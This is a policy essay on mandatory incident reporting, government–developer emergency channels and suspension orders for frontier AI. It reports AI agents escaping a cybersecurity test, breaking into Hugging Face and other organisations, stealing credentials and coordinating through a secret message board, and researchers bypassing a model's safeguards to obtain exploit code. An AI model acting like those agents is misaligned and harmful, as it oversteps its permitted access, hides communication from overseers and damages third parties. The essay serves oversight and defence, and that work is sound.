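All three state laws let a developer comply by following a designated federal reporting rule, if that rule is at least substantially equivalent. Developers would still have to send New York copies of their reports, and Illinois would accept a federal rule only if it also required independent audits. The national standards that the Super Intelligence Force is working on could become such a rule, but there is not yet one to designate. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency, so a secrecy clause in a military contract could conceivably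 keep an incident from being reported to the state.

### Hugging Face and the missing nine days

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in its *Brief independent investigation* (2026) that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents joined the attack. Nobody was physically hurt, but CyberScoop reported that the agents stole cloud credentials. The timeline of the attack is the best evidence so far on how quickly a developer can recognise its own incident.

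*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives several of the key dates, and the others come from news reports.

| July 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI knew |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations | It is running the test |
| 11–13 | Agents attack Hugging Face, which stops them | It has not connected the attack with its agents |
| 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses an attack by AI agents of unknown origin | It contacts Hugging Face to ask about the effects |
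| 19 | OpenAI identifies a related attack on Artifactory, a software store, and revokes credentials | Its cyber tests are involved in a security breach |
| 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to revoke stolen credentials and learns that it already has | The two incidents are the same |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | |

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had also told the public, and the developer had read about the attack and got in touch, but it took another four days for anyone to work out whose agents had carried it out.

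By Willison's dates, OpenAI took nine days to connect itself to the intrusion and went public the next day. Critics have treated this as slow disclosure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI confirmed its role roughly ten days after the intrusion. But OpenAI would comfortably have met a 72-hour deadline, even one that began on 19 July. A stricter deadline would therefore have changed very little, because OpenAI needed to notice its role sooner in order to disclose it sooner.

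It apparently had the means to do so. OpenAI (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. It now plans to monitor its research systems more closely and centralise its incident response. The main cause of the incident was an internal research model that, as CyberScoop notes, OpenAI never meant for public use, so any reporting rule limited to released models would not have covered it. The state laws do cover internal use, and they require large developers to send summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from it, by default every three months.

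It is doubtful that California's law required a report on the Hugging Face incident. Nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion, so the only category left is the one for models that deceive their developers. The agents' use of a secret message board to coordinate suggests deception, but OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably argue that hiding messages isn't the same as deceiving the company to subvert its monitoring, or that the episode didn't show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If either argument held, a law meant to warn the government about dangerous AI would not have required a report on the most alarming AI incident of the summer.

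The public learned the details slowly. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July and promised a technical report. Three days later, neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had given the exact date of the attack, according to *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Fortune, 2026). At the end of the month, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' accounts. OpenAI's 37-page report appeared on 26 August, along with a 91-page analysis by METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation.

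OpenAI asked the two organisations that did the independent analysis to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers what the agents did but leaves out the following week, when OpenAI was working out that it was responsible. That week matters most for a reporting duty, and the public mostly has to rely on OpenAI's own account of who at the company knew what between 13 and 20 July.

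### Medicare and the other test agents

OpenAI's delay in reporting the Australian case is harder to excuse. In June 2026 its agents gained access to a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August but didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, between ten and forty days after finding out.

A 72-hour rule that covered this event would have made a difference, because the government would have known in August or the first days of September. A 15-day rule might have changed nothing if OpenAI learned of the access only in the last few days of August. But none of the three state laws would have required a report, since the access isn't known to have injured anybody. A health ministry would surely want to know that a stranger's software had been inside its systems, even if no patient was harmed.

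Other test agents had reached outside organisations. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident. Later that month the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites over the summer. The public learned of at least some of these events weeks or months after they happened.

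Anthropic's disclosure came nine days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face, which may have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. If so, publicity led to a check that no law required. That speaks well of voluntary disclosure but makes it seem unreliable as a warning system, because a company that finds a problem only after a rival's becomes public will be late in an emergency.

None of these incidents caused mass casualties, so they can't show whether an early report would save lives or whether the agency receiving it would use it well. They are better evidence of how quickly a developer recognises that its own agent is responsible. Agents from two leading developers with strong security teams got into other people's computers, and OpenAI took nine days to recognise that one of the attacks was its own. If an agent did cause mass casualties, hospitals would raise far more alarm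 and the developer might connect the events faster, but it would also have more reason to consult its lawyers before disclosing the connection.

### Tumbler Ridge and the duty to warn

The dispute in Canada was about a person rather than a runaway agent. OpenAI closed the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account in June 2025 but didn't call the police, because it decided that her conversations didn't show a credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone, which was its standard for doing so. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned the company to Ottawa to explain itself.

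OpenAI agreed to loosen its standard so that it could refer a user to the police even when the conversations didn't name a target, a method and a time. It said it would have referred the account under the new standard. It also promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police and a better way to catch banned users who open new accounts. These are the company's promises about its own conduct, and a referral to the police is still a voluntary disclosure by the definitions above.

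No law in the table would have required OpenAI to call the police in June 2025, even if all had been in force and applied in Canada. These laws cover incidents, and at that point there was only a worrying user. The state laws wouldn't have covered the later shooting either, since eight deaths are far below fifty and the chatbot's advice was about firearms. The EU rule might have covered it, if investigators reasonably suspected that the advice had contributed to a death.

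A legal duty to warn the police about dangerous users, though appealing after a massacre, could make attackers harder to find. Even a very accurate monitor flags far more innocent users than plotters. If a company were fined for every missed attacker but not for needless referrals, it would pass on nearly every flag, and the police would have many more reports to search through. Some troubled users would also stop confiding in anyone, though it's hard to know how many.

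The standard OpenAI agreed to is probably about right, if trained people review each case before it goes to the police. Some OpenAI employees had wanted to call the police in June 2025, so the case was more than an automated flag, though nobody can say whether the police would have prevented the shooting. The loss of privacy is much easier to justify when reviewers have read the conversations and think someone may be planning to kill.

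### The costs of reporting early

Privacy is a much weaker objection to incident reports than to police referrals, because no item on the state forms is a user's name or conversation. A developer can tell California that its agents have escaped without disclosing anything about its customers. In the outbreak case, it could report that a user received detailed answers about pathogens and leave the conversations to the FBI and the courts.

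Early reports will contain mistakes. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face's first notice described access to limited internal datasets and credentials. The company's fuller account on 27 July added findings about customer content. Later edits corrected the stated length of the attack and the description of the datasets, and on 30 July the company withdrew its claim that part of the testing software came from an outside project. Dubach thinks Hugging Face was right to include only what it knew at the time in the first notice. If it had waited for the corrected version, the public would have learned of the attack two weeks later.

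Officials can cope with errors in a first report if they treat it as provisional. The greater danger is that a wrong detail sends responders to the wrong place, so the report should separate what the developer has confirmed from what it suspects. California's law helps a little. It prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts good-faith statements that are reasonable in the circumstances.

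Requiring developers to report near misses, such as agents that escape and hurt nobody, would produce many more false alarms, but the number would be manageable. Only a few companies train frontier models, and one small office could read every report even if each company filed one a week. False alarms are therefore a much weaker objection to this kind of reporting than to referring users to the police.

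Legal exposure is the objection most likely to delay a call, and it would be normal for a lawyer to advise the developer to wait until hour 71. The three states exempt incident reports from public records requests, but the reporting sections of their laws don't stop prosecutors or injured people from using a report against the company that filed it. In Illinois, the report goes directly to the attorney general, the only official who can sue for the penalty.

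The European Commission has tried to reassure developers that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to the law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, which adds that it remains to be seen whether this holds in practice. The unfinished American cyber rule would go further, because the 2022 Act keeps the reports themselves out of evidence in court. This removes a company's best reason for not reporting, and victims lose little because they can still sue over the incident and obtain the company's original records.

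Those records are a reason to report quickly. act legal notes the Commission's concern that information about what led up to an incident is often scattered and easily overwritten before the developer knows anything has happened. An early report lets an agency ask the company to preserve its logs while they still exist, which helps responders and can help an innocent developer prove its case.

Other dangerous industries have faced the same trade-offs. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) examined nine cases of incident reporting in safety-critical industries and considered, among other choices, whether a regulator should run the system and how to combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary channels. American aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must report accidents to the government, while pilots can report their own near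 misses, such as nearly landing on the wrong runway, in confidence to NASA. Pilots have more reason to report these mistakes to NASA than to a prosecutor because NASA has no power to punish them.

Developers should have to report near misses by runaway AI agents, because they may be the only ones who know about them. The strongest argument against this is that companies would look less carefully for incidents they would have to report. Keeping the reports out of court reduces that incentive, and so would fining companies more for failing to look than for having an accident. A sensible rule would require a developer to call within a few hours of reasonably suspecting that its agents are inside someone else's systems, whether or not anyone is hurt, and to send a written explanation within days. Ortega's proposed limit of 24 hours would be a tolerable maximum for that call, but most of the avoidable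 harm from runaway agents might happen before then.

New York may be able to act first without new legislation. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (Public.Law, 2026) allows the state's office to consider additional reporting requirements by rule if it decides they would make AI safer and more transparent. A short rule on escaped agents would cover nearly every major developer worldwide, since nearly all of them have users in New York.

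## Emergency channels between governments and developers

In the radiological case, no state law would require the developer to report anything, yet the FBI needs the dead suspect's conversations within hours because they may point to a second target. An emergency channel is a two-way line between government and developer, arranged in advance, for warnings, requests and decisions during a crisis. Either side can start the conversation at any hour, and the person who answers can make decisions or reach someone who can. A report goes in only one direction and may go unread over a weekend.

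Contact alone isn't enough. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face were in contact for four days before anyone realised that OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack. Governments and developers also have to agree beforehand what they may ask each other for and who can approve a request.

### What the channel has to carry

| Message | Usual sender | Example | What the receiver must be able to do |
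|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Either side | A developer reports that its agents are inside hospital networks | Wake the coordinator and alert the hospitals |
| Request to preserve or search records | Government | The FBI asks for a dead suspect's conversations | Freeze the records at once, then get a lawyer's decision on disclosure |
| Request for technical help | Either side | A developer needs biologists to judge its chatbot's answers | Release experts from other work |
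| Containment request | Government | Health officials ask a developer to block detailed biology answers for a day | Restrict a function or close accounts |
| All-clear | Whoever made the request | The FBI has caught the accomplice | Lift restrictions and stop searching |

Preserving conversations and searching them require separate requests to the developer. The developer's duty officer can agree on the spot to preserve them, but a lawyer should decide whether anyone may search them. If officials ask for both at once, they will probably wait longer for an answer about preservation.

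Without an all-clear, the developer has to guess when the emergency is over. It might lift a restriction while the FBI is still looking for an accomplice, or keep searching private conversations for weeks after an arrest.

### The lines that exist already

CAISI has the best technical relationships with developers. Its staff test models under voluntary agreements, so engineers on both sides know one another. But the agreements cover testing, and CAISI has no publicly known emergency desk staffed at night. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) urges policymakers to make CAISI permanent, give it access to classified computers and have its director report to a cabinet-level official. It also recommends adding new duties gradually, and a crisis desk would be an odd choice for the first.

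Other agencies have narrower links to developers. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. So at least one developer already knows people in the department that would send radiation experts to the contaminated district. CISA (2025) published a playbook for sharing information about AI cybersecurity with companies through its Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which has also run tabletop exercises on AI. In the agent case, the collaborative would be a sensible place for the developer to call. The playbook is voluntary, though, and covers only cybersecurity.

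Developers can reach one another through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that had six member companies when CSET described it. CSET suggests that the Forum could also act as a point of contact for national security agencies. In its testimony in *The AI Security Landscape*, the Forum favours building on existing arrangements for sharing information. In the first hour, it could pass a warning from one member to the others, since a suspect who used one company's chatbot may well have used another's. It can't search members' records, and it might not reach developers outside the association.

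Treasury's GOLD EAGLE is more a clearinghouse for software flaws than an emergency channel. The agencies behind it check the flaws that companies submit, remove duplicates and pass them on through a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. Participation is voluntary and creates no duty to report, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) stresses that an organisation under attack should still report the attack through the ordinary incident channels.

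The remaining channels are the teams at technology companies that answer police requests. Under the Stored Communications Act, a company that handles people's messages can give them to the government without a warrant if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury and the matter can't wait. The company must also preserve records for 90 days if the government asks. Congress wrote the act for telephone and email companies, and how it applies to chatbots is less settled.

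A request desk is therefore the only existing channel that could help much in the first hour of the radiological case. It would also help in the outbreak case, by providing the suspect's conversations. But its staff deal with individual accounts. They probably can't restrict a model, and they may not know which engineer could explain what the model did. In the agent case, there is no suspect's account to ask about.

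### Disclosing dangerous capabilities early

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2024) proposes a channel that would open well before an attack. Dual-use capabilities, such as skill at finding software flaws, could seriously endanger security or public safety but may also have good uses. The researchers interviewed 66 experts and adapted a practice from cybersecurity, in which someone who finds a flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public.

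The proposed system has three roles. "Finders", who may be the developer's own testers, outside evaluators or government staff, discover a dangerous capability and report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator identifies the type of danger and sends the report to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can respond. A lead agency would convene a working group of defenders for each danger: HHS for biological weapons, the NNSA for nuclear and radiological ones, and CISA for cyber-attacks. The coordinator would handle dangers from autonomous models itself until a more suitable lead was found. Threats that could kill hundreds of people would go to the president and the National Security Council.

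In one of their examples, a developer discovers partway through training that a model has become much better at breaking into critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council, while the developer tightens its security. Over the following months, agencies and the developer use the model to find and repair weaknesses in infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country has a similar model but achieves little when it attacks.

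That scenario depends on having a year and on nearly everything going well. In an emergency, the proposal would help mainly because every developer would already know the coordinator's number and the officials in the working groups would already have met. It would also make someone in government responsible for the runaway agents in the agent case, which the existing cyber plans don't clearly do. The working groups need a common vocabulary, however. O'Brien and colleagues warn that one official might take a "high" danger to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

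The coordinator would need an estimated 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports a year, or roughly two to nineteen a week. In January 2025 President Trump revoked part of the groundwork for this, an order by President Biden under which developers had to report some test results to the Commerce Department in 2024.

Companies worry that officials will leak the information companies give them. O'Brien and colleagues propose exempting trade secrets from public records requests and, more usefully, telling the coordinator not to collect them. People deciding how to protect a hospital don't need to know a model's architecture or training data. The same worry applies to the Treasury clearinghouse, whose success depends on whether industry trusts it enough to share information, according to GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*.

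Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) makes the more basic objection that government clearinghouses fail to deliver timely, useful information and expand state control over AI. It cites the chronic underperformance of the government's existing automated system for sharing cyber threat information. That record is a good reason to doubt any office that collects thousands of routine reports and sends little back. It is less relevant to an emergency line that might carry a few urgent calls a year, because a developer whose agents have escaped would want the government's help immediately. The concern about state control is stronger, and it is a reason to separate the people who answer emergency calls from those who decide which models a company may release.

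### A sharing centre for the industry

An information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) is an organisation through which companies in one industry warn one another about threats. Banks and hospitals have had them for years. A member that discovers an attack sends the technical details to the centre's analysts, who check them, usually remove the member's name, and circulate a warning. The other members then search their own systems for signs of the same attack.

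Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the plan assigned the work of establishing it to the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the National Cyber Director. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's head of cybersecurity, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026).

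In the agent case, such a centre could be very useful from the second hour onwards. The developer would send it the traces its agents leave, and the centre would pass them to the hospitals' ISAC, which could reach thousands of technicians who had never heard of the developer. The centre would help the FBI less in the radiological case. Its analysts cannot make a company search a customer's records, and circulating a suspect's name among rival firms would be a serious intrusion if the suspect were innocent.

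O'Brien and colleagues prefer a government coordinator for the most dangerous information, because ISACs are usually private and because a centre covering all "AI risks" might receive more reports than it can handle. I think they are right about the volume of reports. A centre that receives both complaints about biased hiring software and warnings of escaped agents needs a separate line for the warnings.

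Developers also disagree with some outsiders about whether the law lets them talk to each other. OpenAI wants policymakers to provide "legal certainty" for sharing threat intelligence and the lessons of incidents. The Internet Governance Project calls the legal obstacles a myth, because the antitrust agencies have maintained for over two decades that legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information doesn't break the law. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because most of what developers would exchange in the first hour is information with no commercial value, such as an attacker's internet address, which the agencies' assurances cover well. The capabilities of a rival's unreleased model are commercially sensitive, and O'Brien and colleagues think sharing them may need a limited exemption.

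### Exchanging plans before the crisis

Even with good telephone lines, governments and developers may discover during an emergency that they planned to respond quite differently. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha) proposes that they exchange plans in advance through a Scenario Response Registry.

A public authority would run the registry, and an independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan for every scenario that concerned them. Each plan would state what would make the organisation act, what it would do, and what people and money it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and tell the organisations about gaps and overlaps. Outsiders might see the scenarios but not the plans.

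Suppose one scenario resembles the radiological case, and the FBI plans to ask the developer for the suspect's conversations and act on them within two hours. The developer plans to disclose them within six hours, because only two of its lawyers can approve an emergency request and neither is on call. Each plan looks reasonable alone, but comparing them shows a four-hour gap, which the developer can close by changing its lawyers' rota.

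This would require few resources, and it would work with only a handful of organisations. Mengesha argues that a useful first version needs little more than scenarios, willing participants, a reviewer and regular exercises. The argument that organisations cooperate less when they can't predict one another rests partly on experiments in which people paid into a common fund to avert a climate disaster. Cooperation collapsed when the players didn't know where the danger threshold lay. Companies in an emergency have other reasons to cooperate, such as fear of blame, so the experiments are only loosely relevant. The four missing hours would be a problem even if everyone were willing to cooperate.

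Mengesha also suggests rewards and penalties. An organisation with good plans might get easier treatment from regulators or become eligible for government contracts, and one that failed to act when its own trigger occurred might forfeit a bond. I'm less convinced by the bond, because a company that could lose money by missing a trigger has an incentive to describe the trigger vaguely, and the registry works only if the plans are precise. Mengesha recognises that organisations may file plans they don't intend to carry out, that companies may lobby to keep awkward scenarios off the list, and that everyone may mistake a full registry for real preparation. Regular exercises would catch some of this, because a plan that no one has prepared to carry out tends to fail when people try to follow it.

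### What nuclear plants do

American nuclear plants have had an emergency channel to their regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), for more than forty years. When the reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated on 28 March 1979, the plant's first call to the NRC reached an answering service. The NRC learned of the accident about forty minutes later, when its regional office opened for the day. In response, it had dedicated telephone lines installed between the plants and its operations centre, which is always staffed.

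The NRC's rules now work as follows:

1. The plant's operators compare their instruments with a list of readings and events that the company wrote in advance. Each entry belongs to one of four emergency classes.
2. They have 15 minutes to declare an emergency once the signs are available to them.
3. They have another 15 minutes to notify state and local governments, which may have to evacuate people.
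4. They call the NRC immediately after that, and no later than an hour after the declaration. If the NRC asks, they must keep the line open.
5. If the dedicated line fails, they use an ordinary telephone or anything else that works. They test their communications with the NRC every month.

The classes carry over fairly well to runaway agents. The right-hand column below is a suggestion, not anyone's policy.

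| NRC class | At a reactor | Possible equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual event | Safety may have weakened, but nobody outside needs to act | Agents try to leave a test, and the safeguards stop them |
| Alert | Safety has weakened substantially, or may have | Agents leave the test but stay within the developer's research systems |
| Site area emergency | Major safety functions have failed or probably will, with the danger mostly confined to the site | Agents spread through the developer's other systems, and staff can't stop them |
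| General emergency | The core is badly damaged or soon will be, and dangerous radiation may leave the site | Agents are running on, or breaking into, other people's computers |

The agent case and the attack on Hugging Face would both start in the top class, even though nobody was hurt in the attack. That is acceptable if the class only determines how fast the developer calls and who joins the call.

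The most valuable nuclear rule to copy is probably the one that sets when the deadline starts running. Reactor operators get 15 minutes from the moment the warning signs are available, whether or not they have understood them. Under such a rule, an AI company could not gain time by failing to check its own warning signs, and the nine days that OpenAI took in July might well have counted as late. But the rule works only if somebody has decided which signs count. Engineers have agreed for decades on what a reactor's temperature and pressure readings mean, while AI developers would have to choose their own warning signs and revise them with each new model.

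Plants notify the people who must protect the public before they notify the regulator, and that order is worth copying too. In the agent case, hospitals would get a warning in the first half hour, even if the developer doesn't yet know which ones are in danger.

The classes work much less well for misuse. A conversation about radioactive material has no equivalent of a site boundary, and the developer may see nothing unusual until the FBI calls. The first warning of a reactor emergency nearly always comes from the plant, but in the outbreak and radiological cases it would come from the government. The developer's duty officer therefore matters at least as much as the one in Washington.

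The NRC also stations its own inspectors at every plant, so it doesn't depend entirely on what the operator tells it. Officials on a call with an AI developer would have a harder time checking its account, though CAISI's testers could help them ask better questions.

### A minimal channel in the radiological case

The government's end of the channel should sit in an operations centre that already runs day and night, such as the FBI's. Staffing one seat for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time people, or about five allowing for holidays. Two seats would therefore use ten of the 15 staff in O'Brien and colleagues' budget, for a call that might come twice a year. A duty officer at an existing centre can take the call, and the coordinator and an expert from CAISI can join from home. Developers can do much the same, since they already keep engineers on call for ordinary outages.

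In the radiological case, an FBI agent finds a chatbot's app on the dead suspect's phone at 6 p.m. (the times are invented). The developer has named at least two contacts. The bureau's duty officer looks them up and reaches the second at 6:10.

The first job of the developer's emergency contact is to verify that the caller is from the FBI. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that hackers posing as police officers had obtained customer data from Apple and Meta the previous year with forged emergency requests. The simplest protection is to hang up and call back on a number that the two sides exchanged months earlier. An attacker could use an AI-generated voice to sound exactly like a known official, but would find it much harder to answer a call to that official's phone.

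At 6.15 the FBI asks the developer to preserve everything in the suspect's account, and the contact does it without consulting anybody. The FBI also asks the developer to leave the account open, because an accomplice who knows the password could log in that evening and the police would want to trace the login. Without this request, a developer trying to help might have closed the account at once.

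The search takes longer. The FBI sends a short written request that identifies the account and explains why it fears a second device. The developer's on-call lawyer decides that the emergency provision applies, and by 7.30 the FBI has the conversations. One mentions a railway station, and another describes the material, so the FBI forwards that description to the Energy Department's experts. Without an agreed procedure, the lawyer might have spent the evening working out whether the company could be sued.

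The company's legal protection ought to be clear well before then, but it's currently patchy. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share cyber threat information from lawsuits and some regulatory action, but a conversation about radioactive material isn't a cyber threat. The Act was also due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. A permanent rule for emergency channels should protect a company that answers a genuine request in good faith, without protecting it from liability for anything its model did before the call.

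Next the FBI wants to know whether other users have asked about the same material, a request that could turn the channel into a means of surveillance. Evidence about this attack supports searching the suspect's contacts, or accounts that share the suspect's payment card, but a search of everyone who has ever asked about radiation would include students, cancer patients and people in the contaminated district asking that evening whether they are safe. The developer's contact should be free to refuse the broader search, and the FBI can go to a judge. The attorney general already has to tell Congress each year how many accounts the Justice Department has received communications from under the emergency provision. Developers could publish their own figures, including how often they refused, which would show whether the emergency procedure was becoming routine.

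The FBI can't pass secret information, such as the name of a possible accomplice from an intelligence source, to a developer's employee who lacks a security clearance. Each developer therefore needs a few cleared people, with at least one on call. Clearances also matter when the sensitive information comes from the developer. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who receives nuclear secrets without authorisation, even from a model that worked them out itself, could be committing a crime. A cleared contact can hand such material to the Energy Department without first asking a colleague to read it. But clearances also make it easier to keep embarrassing facts from the public, so messages should be unclassified by default.

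Nobody asks the developer to suspend its model. At noon the next day the police arrest the accomplice. The FBI sends an all-clear that ends the search but keeps the preservation request in force for the trial.

Officials and company staff who handle emergencies together will come to trust each other, and an official who relies on a developer's engineers may become slow to ask whether the developer was at fault. A record of every call would help if someone outside the channel reviews it afterwards. The people who serve as contacts should also have no part in writing rules for the industry or awarding contracts to it.

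A single desk can fail, and an attack might disable it. In the agent case, the escaped agents could be reading the developer's internal messages while its staff discuss how to stop them. The government and the developer therefore both need a printed list of numbers and a back-up line that doesn't run through the developer's own systems. O'Brien and colleagues describe their central reporting point as a minimum, not a limit, and an emergency channel should be treated the same way. A developer that can't reach the duty officer within ten minutes should call the FBI, CISA or the governor's office, and whoever answers should pass the message on.

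Monthly tests, some of them at night and without notice, would reveal most of these faults. The tester should record how long it takes to reach a person who can freeze an account, not how long it takes for someone to pick up.

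## The power to order a developer to stop

A developer can refuse a request that arrives over an emergency channel. Suppose that in the outbreak case, health officials ask the developer to stop its model from giving detailed biology answers for a day. The developer declines, because hospital laboratories use the model and nobody has shown that it helped the suspect. The officials' lawyers would then look for a law that lets the government order the block. They would find several that might work, but legislators wrote all of them to address other dangers.

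The government has already used one of these laws to stop a frontier model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls against two Anthropic models, and the company shut them off for all customers worldwide. This case is the best evidence so far of how such an order works in practice, although it didn't involve a mass-casualty incident.

### Asking, licensing, suspending and taking control

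Officials need no legal power to ask a developer to act, and can do so with a phone call, but the developer decides whether to comply. For example, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that by 1 July the US government had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

Under a licensing system, a company needs permission for actions such as releasing a model or selling it abroad. Officials can examine the model and set conditions, which usually takes weeks. Licensing can prevent emergencies, but it is normally too slow for one that has already started.

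A suspension order makes a company stop something it is already doing, for a limited time. The company keeps its model and staff and can start again when the order ends. This is the power officials would most likely want in an emergency.

Taking control means the government runs the system itself or directs the company's employees. It would rarely help, because officials would still depend on the engineers who know the model. It is also the hardest to justify legally. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that he couldn't do so without authority from Congress or the Constitution.

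In practice these four can be hard to tell apart. A request is hard to refuse when it comes from someone who could order a suspension. The letter Anthropic received in June formally imposed a licence requirement, but it had the effect of a suspension.

### How Commerce stopped Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable was for the public and had strong safeguards, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

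The administration first tried to persuade Anthropic to hold the models back and failed, an official said in Axios' *Scoop*. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a summary of press reports, adds that officials had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for more time and information, and that Treasury Secretary Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

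At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It barred the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to either model without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

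Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. They were offline by midnight, according to R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco*. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Two weeks of negotiation followed. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 again, and restored access for Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. In his letter, he credited the talks with "significant progress", *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable was available to the public again the next day.

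In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic published a longer list of commitments, some of which continued existing work. It said it would give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and misuse, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

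The promise to notify officials would help most in a mass-casualty incident, because it covers misuse that hasn't yet hurt anyone, and state law mostly doesn't. But the promise is voluntary and applies to only one company.

### What each side said

The government argued that Anthropic had released a dangerous product and refused to fix it. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the bypass made a cyber weapon operable, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he also accused the company of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. The official who spoke to Axios added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks.

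Anthropic replied the same evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had described the bypass only verbally. It also said the flaws it had seen were minor and already known, and that other companies' public models could find them too. The company argued that no developer could release anything if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness. It still supported a government power to block unsafe models, provided a law set out a fair and transparent process.

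Later tests gave Anthropic some support. The company reported that every other model it tried, including older and weaker ones, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report. It also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

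That last point is awkward for the government because Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks. When asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI may have changed its view after further testing, or officials may have worried about something beyond the safeguards. Anthropic has published much more evidence than the government has, but nearly all of it comes from the company's own tests, and the company had a strong incentive to get the models back.

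The order's timing also raised suspicion. Anthropic was already in court against the administration over a separate Pentagon blacklisting, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the new restriction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) pointed out that Commerce could have ended the speculation by publishing what the threat was, what would resolve it, and whether other developers might face the same treatment. Secrecy may have been justified for the technique itself, but it was hardly justified for all of this information.

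### Was using the model an export?

Export controls restrict what people may send out of the country. They also cover some releases of technology to foreigners inside the United States, which lawyers call "deemed exports". The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately and in private. It had often used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never sent one this broad, according to Just Security.

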